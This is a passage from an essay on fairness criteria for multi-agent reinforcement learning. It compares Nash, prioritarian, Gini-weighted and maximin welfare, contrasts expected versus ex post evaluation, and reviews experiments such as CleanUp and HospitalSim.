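Adding the fourth agent changes the choice from B to A, although that agent gains nothing from the switch and the original worst-off agent loses 3. The change in weights as the group grows doesn't fully explain this, because B still ranks first if the fourth agent gets 0.

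Araar and Duclos's interpretation explains the reversal. With ρ = 2, the score is the average return minus the average relative deprivation, where an agent's deprivation is how far it falls short of each better-off agent. The three original agents fall short of the newcomer by a combined 38 under A and 42 under B, because their total return is lower under B. This may be a reason to reconsider B if the returns belong to people who resent being far behind. But it is hard to see why, among warehouse robots, the presence of a well-supplied robot elsewhere in the building should determine whether the worst-off one gets 4 or 1.

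A designer can combine the approaches by applying rank weights to a curved function of each return. Araar and Duclos study the version that uses both ρ and α, and Sakamoto studies a broader class. Unlike pure rank weights, the combination responds to absolute levels. However, unaffected agents can still change how it ranks outcomes unless the rank weights are equal.

### One person's prospects and several people's shares

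In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that prioritarians treat one person's possible futures as if they belonged to different people. In their example, someone has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment or a slight one and must take a treatment beforehand. One treatment would make the very severe impairment somewhat less bad, the other would cure the slight one, and the person reasonably regards them as equally good. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger choosing for this person may also be indifferent, but that if half of a group will develop each impairment, the stranger should help those who will be worse off. Prioritarianism favors the worse-off state in both cases, so it doesn't seem to account for the difference between them.

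Suppose, for example, that an agent will end up with a return of 1 or 9, with equal probability. One measure would raise the 1 to 2, and another would raise the 9 to 15. The first adds 0.5 to the agent's expected return and the second adds 3. A prioritarian who applies the logarithm to the agent's final return still ranks the first measure higher, because ln 2 is larger than ln(15/9). Choosing the first measure leaves the agent with a lower expected return than the second would, and no other agent benefits.

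Parfit's 2012 reply distinguishes the benefits people can expect from those they actually receive. A prioritarian can hold that how badly off someone would actually be matters even when only one person is involved, and that it therefore isn't a mistake to favor the treatment for the very severe impairment. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. At worst, it ignores the unity of an individual's life, which needn't count against it as a view about distributive justice.

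If the designer applies the logarithm to expected returns instead, the problem disappears for a single agent, because the measure with the higher expected return always ranks higher. However, the rule then doesn't take into account how badly things turn out. Gini-weighted welfare reproduces the pattern that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want. With one agent, the score is just the return, so raising 1 to 2 and raising 9 to 10 are equally good in expectation. With two agents, one at 1 and the other at 9, the same gains add 0.75 and 0.25 respectively when ρ = 2. Anyone who finds the objection convincing therefore has a reason to prefer rank weights, provided the returns matter morally.

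### Zero and negative returns

The sum of logarithms is defined only when every return is positive, and in many learning tasks some returns are zero or negative. As any agent's return approaches zero, the sum falls without limit and that agent's weight grows without limit. An agent with a return of 0.01 has a thousand times the weight of one with a return of 10. The product of returns can still be computed when some are negative, but it no longer measures welfare. The returns (−2, −3, 4) have the same product as (2, 3, 4), and lowering the first agent's return from −2 to −4 doubles that product.

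Tu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the fairness measure is defined for the returns of every possible policy. That is a demanding assumption even in their own taxi model. Driving without a passenger costs a driver money, so a policy that keeps sending a taxi around empty gives its driver a negative return. The geometric mean isn't defined for that return, yet a learning algorithm might well try the policy early in training.

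Adding a constant to every return is an easy fix, but it changes the rule. In the running example, Nash welfare ranks B above A, but adding more than about 2.6 to each return before taking logarithms ranks A first. Adding a constant works like lowering every agent's fallback, so the designer needs a reason for the chosen value beyond preventing a software crash.

Another option is to extend the power function below zero by mirroring it, so that a return of −4 scores −2 under the square root. The mirrored part is convex, so the rule prefers returns of (−4, 0), which score −2, to the more equal (−2, −2), which have the same total but score about −2.8. This helps explain an apparent conflict between two results. Araar and Duclos prove that combining rank weights with a power function respects the transfer principle, but they assume positive incomes. Sakamoto allows negative values and finds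 that, among combinations of this kind, only a form without the curvature respects the principle.

### How reinforcement learning researchers defend the Gini rule

Gini-weighted welfare has the practical advantage of working for any real numbers, but researchers usually give other reasons for using it. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a plain sum is efficient and impartial but generally not equitable, and adopts the Gini rule as a "canonical choice" among concave welfare functions. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives a fuller defense. With positive, strictly decreasing weights, the rule satisfies efficiency (the strong Pareto principle), equity (the transfer principle) and impartiality (anonymity). It is also simple, has well-understood axioms and includes several other rules as special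 cases.

The Gini rule satisfies efficiency, equity and impartiality, but prioritarian welfare does too when returns are positive. These three criteria therefore don't favor the Gini rule over prioritarian welfare. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) simply presents the power family and the Gini rule side by side as examples of the welfare-function approach.

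The Gini-weighted score is the lowest of the weighted sums produced by assigning a fixed set of weights to the agents in every possible order. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* concludes that an algorithm therefore needs to search only among policies that are best for some fixed weighted sum. Its proof finds a suitable policy for each order of the weights, but the policy may differ between orders. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the Gini rule ranks (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10), which no fixed weighted sum can do, as the section on the sum showed. The conclusion holds if the designer can mix policies at random and cares about expected returns, because an even mixture of the two unequal options then beats (4, 4).

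These arguments also do not determine the weights. *LEMUR* halves them at each rank and describes the choice of welfare function as a normative question for other work. A higher Gini-weighted score also does not guarantee that everyone is better off. With two teachers and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, moving from (3, 3) to (2.9, 4) raises the score while making one teacher worse off. *LEMUR* nevertheless reports a higher score than a rival method and takes this as a sign that its policy serves both teachers better.

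### Choosing how much priority to give

Sometimes the choice of parameter makes no difference. Tu and colleagues prove that if the participants are identical, a policy that maximizes their average return and treats them interchangeably is best under every fairness measure in the class they study. If three identical robots draw lots for the roles in A, each has an expected return of 7.33, which is better than B or C under every rule discussed here. This holds only if welfare is judged by expected returns, and it doesn't apply when one robot is slower than the others or works for someone with different needs.

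When the parameter does matter, designers can choose it with a thought experiment about leaky transfers. Suppose one agent has k times the return of another, and the designer would accept a small transfer from the first to the second as long as at least a share s of it arrived. Then α = ln(1/s)/ln k. A designer who would accept a loss of up to three quarters when one agent has four times as much has an α of 1, and to be consistent should accept a loss of up to fifteen sixteenths when one agent has 16 times as much. If the acceptable loss depends only on the agents' ranks and not on the size of the gap, Gini weights describe the designer's views better.

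Researchers have put similar questions to members of the public, and the answers vary widely. Yoram Amiel and colleagues asked students leaky-transfer questions about income in a 1999 study and got lower values of α than economists usually assume. Matthew Robson and colleagues surveyed people in England about health in 2017 and got a median of about 11. Healthy life expectancy differs much less between groups than income does, so this value makes a health gain for the poorest fifth of the population count only six to seven times as much as one for the richest fifth. With returns of 1 and 12, the same α would make a unit count hundreds of billions of times as much for the poorer agent. A designer should therefore check the weights a value of α produces before using it in a new setting.

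It is often better to report a range for α than a single value. Parfit warns that figures for how well off people are "misleadingly suggest precision", and a single value of α can likewise make a judgment about fairness look more precise than it is. In the running example, a designer who thinks α lies between 0.7 and 4 can choose B without narrowing the range. One who thinks it lies between 0.4 and 0.8 can't yet choose between A and B, and should ask whether an extra 7 units for the first two agents is worth a loss of 3 to the third.

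## Fairness over time and under chance

After choosing a rule and its parameters, a designer has to decide which numbers to put into it. These can be the rewards at each step, the returns the agents collect in one episode, or their expected returns, which average over every episode that chance might produce. The utilitarian sum ranks joint policies the same way in all three cases, but the other rules often don't.

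Suppose one joint policy flips a fair coin before each episode, and the two agents' returns are (10, 0) after heads and (0, 10) after tails. Another policy always gives (4, 4). The coin policy has expected returns of (5, 5), so maximin applied to expected returns ranks it higher, by 5 to 4. But the lower return in every episode is 0 under the coin policy, so the expected value of the minimum ranks the second policy higher, by 4 to 0.

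| Rule | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Coin (10 to 8) | Coin (10 to 8) |
| Maximin | Coin (5 to 4) | Certainty (4 to 0) |
| Nash (geometric mean) | Coin (5 to 4) | Certainty (4 to 0) |
| Prioritarian (square root) | Coin (4.47 to 4) | Certainty (4 to 3.16) |
| Gini-weighted (3/4 and 1/4) | Coin (5 to 4) | Certainty (4 to 2.5) |

Each of these rules is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its expected welfare can't exceed the welfare of the expected returns, as Fan and colleagues point out. The two are always equal for the sum.

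The same problem arises over time, even without chance. Suppose an episode lasts two rounds, and in each round the agents collect either 4 each or 10 and 0. The table shows the maximin scores of four policies.

| Policy | Lowest reward in each round, added up | Expected lowest return | Lowest expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 each in both rounds | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Taking turns at 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
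| A new coin toss each round | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| One coin toss for both rounds | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Scoring each round separately is convenient because a standard algorithm can treat the lowest reward at each step as an ordinary reward and add it up. But it gives no credit for taking turns, which looks unfair in each round but leaves both agents with 10 at the end. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example, in which two users have already received (10, 0) and the agent can add (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, (5, 5) scores higher on future rewards alone, by 5 to 2, but (0, 10) scores higher on totals that include past rewards, by 10 to 7.

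### One deployment or many episodes

Reinforcement learning researchers call a function that turns a list of returns into one number a scalarization function. If G is the list of returns from a single episode and W is the welfare function, the two orders of aggregation are:

Scalarized expected return (SER): W(E[G])

Expected scalarized return (ESR): E[W(G)]

Much of the literature on fair agents applies the welfare function to expected returns. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, for example, do this with all their fairness measures. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues argue in *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* that it is sometimes more suitable to apply the function to each run's returns and then take the expectation, because a policy may have to do well each time it runs. They give the example of power plants that supply different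 parts of a city, where a neighborhood that has no electricity today gains little from a double supply tomorrow.

SER makes more sense when the same agents go through many episodes and their returns add up. In the coin example, the expected lowest total after one episode is 0 under the coin policy and 4 under the certain policy. The coin policy overtakes the certain one at 16 episodes, and after 100 its expected lowest total is about 460, compared with 400. This requires a new toss for each episode. If a single toss decides which agent gets the 10 in every episode, the gap between the agents grows with each episode.

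Training can work like that single toss. Suppose every training run leaves one agent with a return of 10 and the other with 0, and the random seed determines which agent gets the 10. The average returns over many runs are (5, 5), but the designer will deploy the agents from only one run.

Agents that act separately may also be unable to produce the lottery that SER recommends. Chouaki and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each choose between two actions, with rewards for two objectives. The objectives get (5, 5) if both agents choose the second action, (1, 1) if both choose the first, and (11, 0) or (0, 11) if the agents choose differently. An even mixture of the two unequal outcomes has expected returns of (5.5, 5.5), so its Nash product under SER is 30.25, compared with 25 for (5, 5). Under ESR, the mixture scores 0. But the agents need a shared random signal to produce this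 mixture. If each agent tosses its own coin, the expected returns are only (4.25, 4.25).

### Diamond's case for fair lotteries

Economists call the two orders the ex ante and ex post approaches and, according to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), have often hesitated between them. Much of the dispute goes back to Peter Diamond, who in 1967 objected to Harsanyi's argument for the utilitarian sum. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate the objection with two patients who have an equal claim to one kidney. Many people think a lottery is better than simply giving the kidney to one of them. Harsanyi's planner is indifferent, because one patient gets the kidney either way.

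Diamond thought that a lottery gives both people a "fair shake". Ranking the lottery above the gift for this reason means rejecting Harsanyi's premise that the planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory. It also violates a condition called state dominance, because no result of the lottery is better than the gift.

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair lottery is a different outcome from being passed over, and that a proper measure of well-being would record the difference. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but they question whether anyone can redescribe the outcomes this way without contradiction. Ordinary returns don't record the difference, so a list such as (10, 0) doesn't show whether the second agent ever had a chance.

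*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) compares three options on which the positions disagree. Each has an expected total of 1, so the sum ranks them equally.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the prize | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

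Fleurbaey suggests that the third option is intuitively the best and the first is the worst. Neither maximin score gives that ranking, though the average of the two does. In later work, Fleurbaey rejects such averages because they combine the drawbacks of both approaches. The intuition also depends on what is at stake. Some people would rather accept one certain death than an even chance of two deaths or none, which puts the first option above the third. Someone who needs at least one working robot also has reason to avoid the third option.

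### Fleurbaey's case for judging final outcomes

Fleurbaey begins his reply to Diamond with a device that selects who wins a prize and has the winner's name written on it. An impartial evaluator doesn't care whether the name is Ann or Bob, so covering the name shouldn't change the evaluation. A coin is much like a device with a covered name, since the way someone tosses it already determines how it will land. If the evaluator is indifferent between using the device and giving the prize to Ann, then tossing a coin is no better than giving it to her.

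The argument is convincing if only the final distribution matters. Diamond's supporters can answer that a lottery prevents favoritism. Fleurbaey partly agrees, since the gift looks worse if Ann got it because she is the niece of the king's butler. If an earlier coin toss selected her, the gift no longer seems worse than tossing a coin now.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, makes a stronger objection to averaging first. Suppose climate change will harm either low or high latitudes and benefit the other, and well-being will become far more unequal either way. If everyone's expected well-being stays the same, a planner who looks only at expectations will consider the change harmless, despite knowing that the result will be a disaster by the planner's own standards. Similarly, in the coin example, a designer who applies maximin to expected returns chooses the coin policy,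 although (4, 4) is better by maximin whichever way the coin lands.

Averaging first can also lead to endless coin tosses. After heads, the expected returns are (10, 0), and a second toss would restore (5, 5). Hammond and other economists considered this absurd. The usual reply is that decisions may depend on the past, and the first toss already gave each side its chance. Software that replans at every step still has the problem, but a policy fixed during training avoids it because nothing recomputes the objective mid-episode.

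Judging final outcomes also has a drawback, because it can select a policy that lowers every agent's expected return, as (4, 4) does compared with the coin. The strong Pareto principle then fails for expected returns. Chouaki and colleagues note that the theorem by Mandal and Gan, which singles out the Nash product, therefore doesn't apply to ESR. Fleurbaey doesn't think the planner should defer to such expectations. The agents agree on the coin policy only because they don't know how the coin will land, and one of them would object if they knew.

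That defense doesn't apply when all the agents share the same luck. Suppose a coin toss decides between (8, 8) and (2, 2), so each agent expects 5. The expected sum of logarithms ranks this gamble below a guaranteed (4.5, 4.5), although the gamble gives both agents a higher expected return and never creates inequality. The expected product, which Chouaki and colleagues use, ranks guaranteed returns in the same order as the sum of logarithms, but it makes the opposite mistake with this lottery, ranking it above a guaranteed (5.5, 5.5).

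Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each outcome to its equally distributed equivalent before averaging. For Nash welfare this is the geometric mean, which makes the gamble as good as a certain (5, 5). Fleurbaey proves that the planner must rank options this way if the ranking respects dominance, follows expected returns when everyone shares the same luck, and prefers a certain outcome that is better for everyone. Maximin and Gini-weighted welfare with weights that sum to 1 already have the required form.

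The remaining difficulty is that the returns of unaffected agents can change the decision. Suppose agent 1 can have a certain 2 or an even chance of 5 or 0, while agent 2 gets 2 whatever happens. The gamble lowers the expected minimum from 2 to 1. If agent 2 gets 6 instead, the gamble raises it from 2 to 2.5. Fleurbaey worries that the well-being of past generations could affect today's choices in this way. But requiring the planner to avoid the problem by accepting any gamble that benefits, in expectation, a group with identical luck while everyone else's return stays fixed leads back to a weighted sum when combined with dominance.

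Even the sum reconciles the two approaches only when everyone accepts the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a planner can combine the approaches under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where individuals may disagree about them.

### When to remember and when to randomize

The Bellman equation finds the best policy by working backward. It is suited to the sum but generally fails for the other rules, for different reasons under ESR and SER.

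Under ESR, the reason is that the best action can depend on past rewards, as in the section on the sum. Fan and colleagues show how much this can matter with an example involving n users. A randomly chosen user first gets a reward of 1, and the learner then chooses one user to leave out while everyone else gets 1. It should leave out the user who already has a reward, but the state is the same whichever user that is. A learner with memory can always choose correctly, so everyone gets 1 and the expected Nash welfare is 1. Without memory, the expected Nash welfare is at most 1/n, because someone gets nothing unless the learner guesses the right user.

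Adding the running totals R to the state, the remedy mentioned earlier, works if the reward for each step is the change in welfare, W(R + r) − W(R). These changes add up to the welfare of the final totals, apart from a constant, so an ordinary algorithm can maximize expected welfare. Fan and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation. It estimates each user's future rewards, adds them to what the user has already received and picks the action with the highest welfare. The estimates converge, but they assume that later choices will ignore the past, so the policy may not be the best one.

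Under SER, running totals aren't enough, because the best action can depend on what the policy would have done if chance had gone differently. Suppose a fair coin toss leads to one of two states. After heads, the choice is between payoffs of (10, 0) and (4, 4), and after tails, between (0, 10) and (4, 4). Taking the unequal option in both states gives each agent an expected return of 5, which is the best possible result under maximin. But working backward and applying maximin in each state leads to (4, 4) both times, so each agent gets only 4. Choosing (10, 0) after heads is optimal only because the policy would have chosen (0, 10) after tails.

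However, SER doesn't require memory in a finite environment where a central learner observes the full state, including the time step. By randomizing its actions, a memoryless policy can match any expected returns that a policy with memory can achieve. In the example with n users, leaving someone out at random gives everyone an expected return of 1, so it scores as high under SER as the policy with memory. But with ten users, the random policy leaves somebody with nothing in nine episodes out of ten.

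Under SER, randomizing can beat every deterministic choice, as the coin policy does. Under ESR, a learner that tracks the totals never needs to randomize, because a lottery between two policies can't have higher expected welfare than the better of the two. SER is also easier to compute for Nash welfare, since the hardness result in the section on the sum applies only to ESR.

### Does fairness require averaging first?

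*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on making an already trained agent fairer, argues that maximizing expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, so designers must maximize the welfare of expected returns instead. But nonlinearity only explains why the two objectives differ, not which one is fair. Jensen's inequality supports the opposite conclusion when the welfare function is concave, because expected welfare is then at most the welfare of expected returns. For example, if the expected lowest return is 4, every agent's expected return must be at least 4. But the lowest expected return can be 5 even if some agent gets nothing in every episode, as long as it isn't always the same agent.

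The paper's own method also optimizes the objective that the paper rejects. The method adds running totals to the state and rewards each change in welfare. The paper proves that this maximizes the expected welfare of the final totals, but then treats it as equivalent to maximizing the welfare of expected returns. The two are equivalent if chance doesn't affect the totals, but in the coin example the method would choose (4, 4) and the stated objective would choose the coin. The paper computes its reported scores by averaging the returns and then applying the welfare function, so it evaluates the method on a different objective from the one used in training.

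An example in the paper shows why the difference matters. Two users have received either (10, 2) or (2, 10), and the agent can give one more unit to either. The paper recommends helping whoever has less. Suppose the two histories are equally likely. Always helping the worse-off user gives final totals of (10, 3) or (3, 10), and always helping the better-off user gives (11, 2) or (2, 11). Both policies have expected returns of (6.5, 6.5), so the paper's stated objective gives them the same value, and only expected welfare supports the paper's recommendation.

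Fan and colleagues instead maximize expected welfare, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and balanced only on average. This is right for agents that meet once, or for losses that later gains can't repair, but it is too strict for agents that meet a hundred times and care only about their totals. For them, it would reduce the lowest total by about 60 units to avoid unequal episodes that mostly cancel out.

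A designer who isn't sure which case applies can compute both scores from the same test episodes. With maximin, the two scores are equal only if the same agent does worst, or ties for worst, in every episode. A large gap means the worst-off agent changes between episodes, and the designer then has to find out whether the agents will meet often enough for their luck to even out.

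## What agents did when trained under different welfare functions

In several recent experiments, agents trained on a fair objective collected a higher total return than agents trained on the sum of returns. In another, training on a fair objective lowered the total. A fair objective can produce a higher total because a learning algorithm trained on the sum may stop far short of the joint policy that maximizes it. If the algorithm found that policy, training on any other objective could at best match its total.

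### From computed policies to learned ones

In 2014, Zhang and Shah avoided the uncertainty of learning by computing policies from a complete model of a factory whose workstations share resources. Besides the linear programming mentioned earlier, they give a faster method for maximizing the lowest return with a small weight on the total. It treats the problem as a game between two imaginary players, where one picks a joint policy and the other picks the agent whose return counts as the score. The method solves a small version of the game with a few policies and agents, adds each player's best reply, and repeats until neither player can do better. The first player's mixture of policies is then optimal.

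Zhang and Shah judge the result more favorable than the solution obtained by maximizing the sum. Their judgment is about distribution, since no policy can have a higher total than an exact maximizer of the sum.

In 2021, Matthieu Zimmer and colleagues used a method called SOTO to train agents with welfare functions. This is the method that let one agent monopolize a server in an experiment described earlier. Each SOTO agent has one policy trained to maximize the agent's own reward and another trained to maximize a welfare function for the team. The welfare function can be Gini-weighted or come from the power family with inequality aversion α. SOTO has since become a standard baseline, as has FEN, a 2019 method in which a controller switches between an efficient policy and several fairer ones.

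### Three times as many apples

CleanUp is a simulated world with an orchard and a river. Apples stop growing if the river becomes too dirty, but agents get a reward only for harvesting apples, so each has an incentive to leave the cleaning to the others.

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in CleanUp, each with its own neural network and a view of only its immediate surroundings. In one condition, every agent tried to maximize the sum of all the agents' expected returns. In the other, every agent tried to maximize the sum of the logarithms of those returns, which is Nash welfare with a fallback of zero. Both conditions used MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm. By the end of training, the agents trained on Nash welfare harvested about 120 apples per episode, in similar shares. The agents trained on the sum of returns harvested about 40. Only two of them learned to harvest, and the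 Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

If two agents took all 40 apples, a Gini coefficient of 0.8 means that one got about 32 and the other about 8. The average under Nash training was about 17, so the best harvester probably did worse there, which would mean the switch to Nash training was not a Pareto improvement. But all six rules, including the sum, would rank the Nash-trained outcome higher, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one rule to another as a standard for judging outcomes.

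The low total shows that training on the sum failed, since the same agents could harvest 120 apples. The inequality doesn't show this, because the highest possible total might go to only a few harvesters if other agents specialize in cleaning.

Xu and colleagues in effect blame the credit assignment problem described earlier, since each agent's learning signal includes everyone's apples. Nash training divides each agent's contribution to the signal by that agent's expected return. If one agent expects 32 apples and another expects 0.5, an extra apple for the second counts 64 times as much as one for the first. The idle agent's first successful harvest therefore has a large effect on what it learns, while variation in the star harvester's returns has little effect.

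An experiment with partial altruism fits this explanation. Each agent gave its own logarithmic return a weight of 1, and the experiment varied the weight it gave to every other agent's. A weight of 0.7 on the others gave the highest total. A weight of 1, which is Nash welfare, gave the lowest total and the least equality. At 0.2, the agents did too little cleaning. In a rough model where all seven agents' contributions vary independently by the same amount, a weight of 1 on everyone makes the variance of an agent's signal seven times that of its own contribution. A weight of 0.7 on the others reduces this to about four times. Agents may therefore achieve higher Nash welfare by training on some other objective.

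Xu and colleagues also derive how much weight agents must give each other's logarithmic payoffs for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium in two-player dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, changed so that an exploited cooperator gets 0.5 instead of 0, their formula gives a weight of about 0.29, compared with 0.8 for ordinary payoffs. This lower threshold can't explain the gap between 120 and 40 apples, because those agents gave one another full weight under both objectives, and in the two-player game full weight makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium with either kind of payoff.

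### A smaller advantage over stronger methods

In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer algorithms for training on the sum, as suggested in the first study. They used HATRPO and HAPPO, in which agents update their policies one after another and each takes account of the changes already made. They compared training on the sum with training at α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, in CleanUp and in Common Harvest, where apples regrow only near other apples and greedy harvesting can wipe out the supply.

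The fair versions had lower Gini coefficients, but they no longer collected three times as many apples. Their totals were "slightly" better than those of agents trained on the sum in Harvest, and the advantage in CleanUp was "minimal". The agents trained on the sum also learned to keep the apples in Harvest growing until the end of the episode. According to the paper's abstract, the fair algorithms perform better "from a utilitarian point of view", which suggests a larger difference than the results show.

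The second study supports the view that poor training on the sum caused much of the original gap. The test is imperfect because its episodes last 500 steps instead of 100 and it omits MAPPO trained on the sum. The first study's Nash-trained MAPPO matched or beat the new fair algorithms on total apples in both games.

Settings also varied between conditions. In Harvest, HAPPO used a higher learning rate for α = 1 and α = 1.5 than for the sum. The best-controlled comparison is HATRPO in Harvest, where the listed settings were the same for every objective. The fair versions were only slightly ahead there too.

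Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method never lowers the fair objective from one update to the next and approaches a Nash equilibrium of that objective. The theory behind HATRPO already gave the same guarantee for the sum. Neither guarantee rules out getting stuck at a poor equilibrium. The two robots that avoid lifting in the earlier example are at such an equilibrium, because neither can improve the team's reward by lifting alone.

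Training became unstable when α was above 1, for much the same reason that maximin training is noisy. If the worst-off agent explores badly, its errors dominate the updates for the whole team. The method adds 0.1 to every expected return to avoid dividing by zero, so an agent with an expected return of 0 has about 100 times the weight of one with a return of 10 when α is 1, and about 1,000 times when α is 1.5.

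### Gini weights and mediators

In *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) report higher totals with a Gini-weighted objective. Their algorithm, FAPPO, adapts IPPO, a method in which each agent learns independently. They tested it with three agents on a small grid with random movement, and with ten agents in a game called Matthew Effect, where catching a ghost makes an agent larger and faster, which helps it catch the next one.

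In both environments, FAPPO and a variant with communication had the highest totals and the least variation between agents, and they raised the return of the worst-off agent. The other methods included IPPO and three that learn from a shared team reward, COMA, VDN and QMIX. SOTO and FEN did badly on the grid. Siddique and colleagues think this is probably because both methods need information about neighboring agents.

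It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the welfare function. In the objective as written, each agent's policy affects only its own return, so the Gini weight just multiplies the agent's own learning signal. A worse-off agent would then learn in larger steps, but a better-off agent would have no reason to help it. The formula for the final updates doesn't include the weights. Running the same algorithm with equal weights would help show whether the welfare function made a difference.

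Dodwadmath and Maghsudi designed a mediator that picks leaders to raise the lowest return in a group. They tested it with groups of two and four agents in repeated matrix games and a resource-collection game. The lowest return was usually higher with the mediator than with a fixed leader, leaders who took turns or leaders chosen by vote.

They didn't report totals, but the payoffs show that fairness needn't have reduced them. In the two-player version of Chicken, a selfish leader gets 7 and the follower 2, while braking gives both 6. Over four rounds, each agent gets 18 if they take turns as the selfish leader and 24 if they always brake. Similarly, the fair resource is worth 4 to each agent, while the unfair one is worth 5 to the leader and 1 to the follower. The same actions would have been best for a mediator that maximized the sum.

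The objective alone often wasn't enough to make leaders act fairly. A simpler mediator also maximized the lowest expected return, but it didn't reward leaders for past behavior or threaten to transfer rewards at the end. Its leaders switched between fair and selfish actions in the matrix games, and the results varied widely. The full mediator, with both incentives, reached the best possible lowest return in Chicken and came close in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. So with self-interested agents, the designer's added incentives can matter as much as the choice of welfare function.

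### A hospital that treated fewer patients

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* that fairness reduced efficiency. They started with PPO, the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO, and added a penalty for the gap in average reward between a disadvantaged group and everyone else. The penalty has one part for the gap in the last episode and another for the gap in predicted future rewards.

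In Allelopathic Harvest, agents compete to grow red or blue berries, and half of each team can move only every other turn. Policies with smaller gaps between slow and fast agents generally collected less than ordinary PPO. FEN had the smallest gap, but its rewards were low and unequally distributed across individuals. Two groups with returns of (0, 10) and (5, 5) have the same average, so a penalty based on group averages can miss severe inequality within a group.

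HospitalSim has three learning agents, which direct patients to wards, assign escorts to patients with impaired mobility and move doctors between wards. The group penalty applies to the patients' rewards. With 300 patients arriving each day, the results were:

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between patient groups | Minutes waiting for an escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 3.94 |
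| Fair-PPO, smallest gap | 68.7 | 5.31 | 4.07 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 4.54 |
| SOTO (α = 1) | 240.0 | 9.10 | 4.51 |

Fair-PPO, the version with the penalty, reduced the gap by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients. Impaired patients also waited slightly longer for an escort. This looks like leveling down, but confirming it would require the impaired patients' average reward. SOTO, which used a welfare function, treated more than twice as many patients as PPO. Its gap was a third larger, but a gap can grow even when both groups do better.

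A second set of results makes it less certain how much fairness reduced the number of patients treated. In these results, La Malfa and colleagues use a different fairness penalty and report that ordinary PPO treated 63.9 patients a day instead of 105.9. PPO has no fairness penalty, so changing the penalty shouldn't affect it. The paper doesn't explain this difference of 42 patients, which is larger than the drop of 37 attributed to fairness in the table. If the difference comes from random variation between training runs, the experiment can't show the size of fairness's effect.

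### Can a fair objective raise the total?

These results are compatible. Fair-PPO gives up some reward to close a gap, and its penalty can favor leveling down, which Nash and power-family welfare never do. The comparisons also use different baselines. La Malfa and colleagues measure how much reward is lost to fairness relative to ordinary PPO, which doesn't maximize the sum of the patients' or berry pickers' rewards. Agents trained on a fair objective may collect less than agents pursuing their own rewards in one environment and more than poorly trained utilitarian agents in another.

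Fairness can help more in social dilemmas. When apples depend on a clean river, an agent that neglects the river lowers everyone's returns, and a policy that gets all the agents to contribute can raise both the total and the minimum. But training on the sum also rewards those contributions. If training on a fair objective produces a higher total, then either the algorithm failed to find the best policy for the sum, or the result comes from chance or a difference between the training and test measures. Discounting is one such difference: with a discount factor of 0.99, an apple at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much during training as an apple at the start, but both count equally in the final tally.

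A fair objective can help an algorithm escape a bad local optimum. Suppose two agents have returns of (20, 1), and the only route to (18, 18) passes through (18, 2). The first step lowers the sum from 21 to 20, so an algorithm that accepts only increases in the sum stays at (20, 1). The same step raises the Nash product from 20 to 36, so an algorithm that accepts only increases in the product can continue to (18, 18), where the sum is 36.

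The reverse can also happen. If the agents start at (5, 5) and must pass through (2, 10) to reach (12, 12), the first step raises the sum from 10 to 12 but lowers the Nash product from 25 to 20. Whether a fair objective makes training easier therefore depends on the environment. The CleanUp results suggest that a fair objective sometimes helps when many agents must learn to contribute, but the advantage may shrink or disappear with a better algorithm.

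### How much evidence there is

| Study | Environment and learning agents | Fair objective and comparison | Total | Lowest return | Inequality | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, first study | CleanUp, 7 | Nash or sum | About 120 or 40 apples | Higher | Lower | Not stated |
| Xu and colleagues, second study | CleanUp and Harvest, number not stated | Power family or sum | Slightly higher | Not reported | Lower | Not stated |
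| Siddique and colleagues | Random grid, 3; Matthew Effect, 10 | Gini-weighted or standard methods | Higher | Higher | Lower | Not stated |
| Dodwadmath and Maghsudi | Matrix games and resource collection, 2 or 4 | Maximin mediator or other ways of choosing leaders | Not reported | Usually higher | Not reported | 5 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Allelopathic Harvest, number not stated; HospitalSim, 3 | Group penalty or ordinary PPO | Generally lower | Not reported | Smaller group gap | Not stated |

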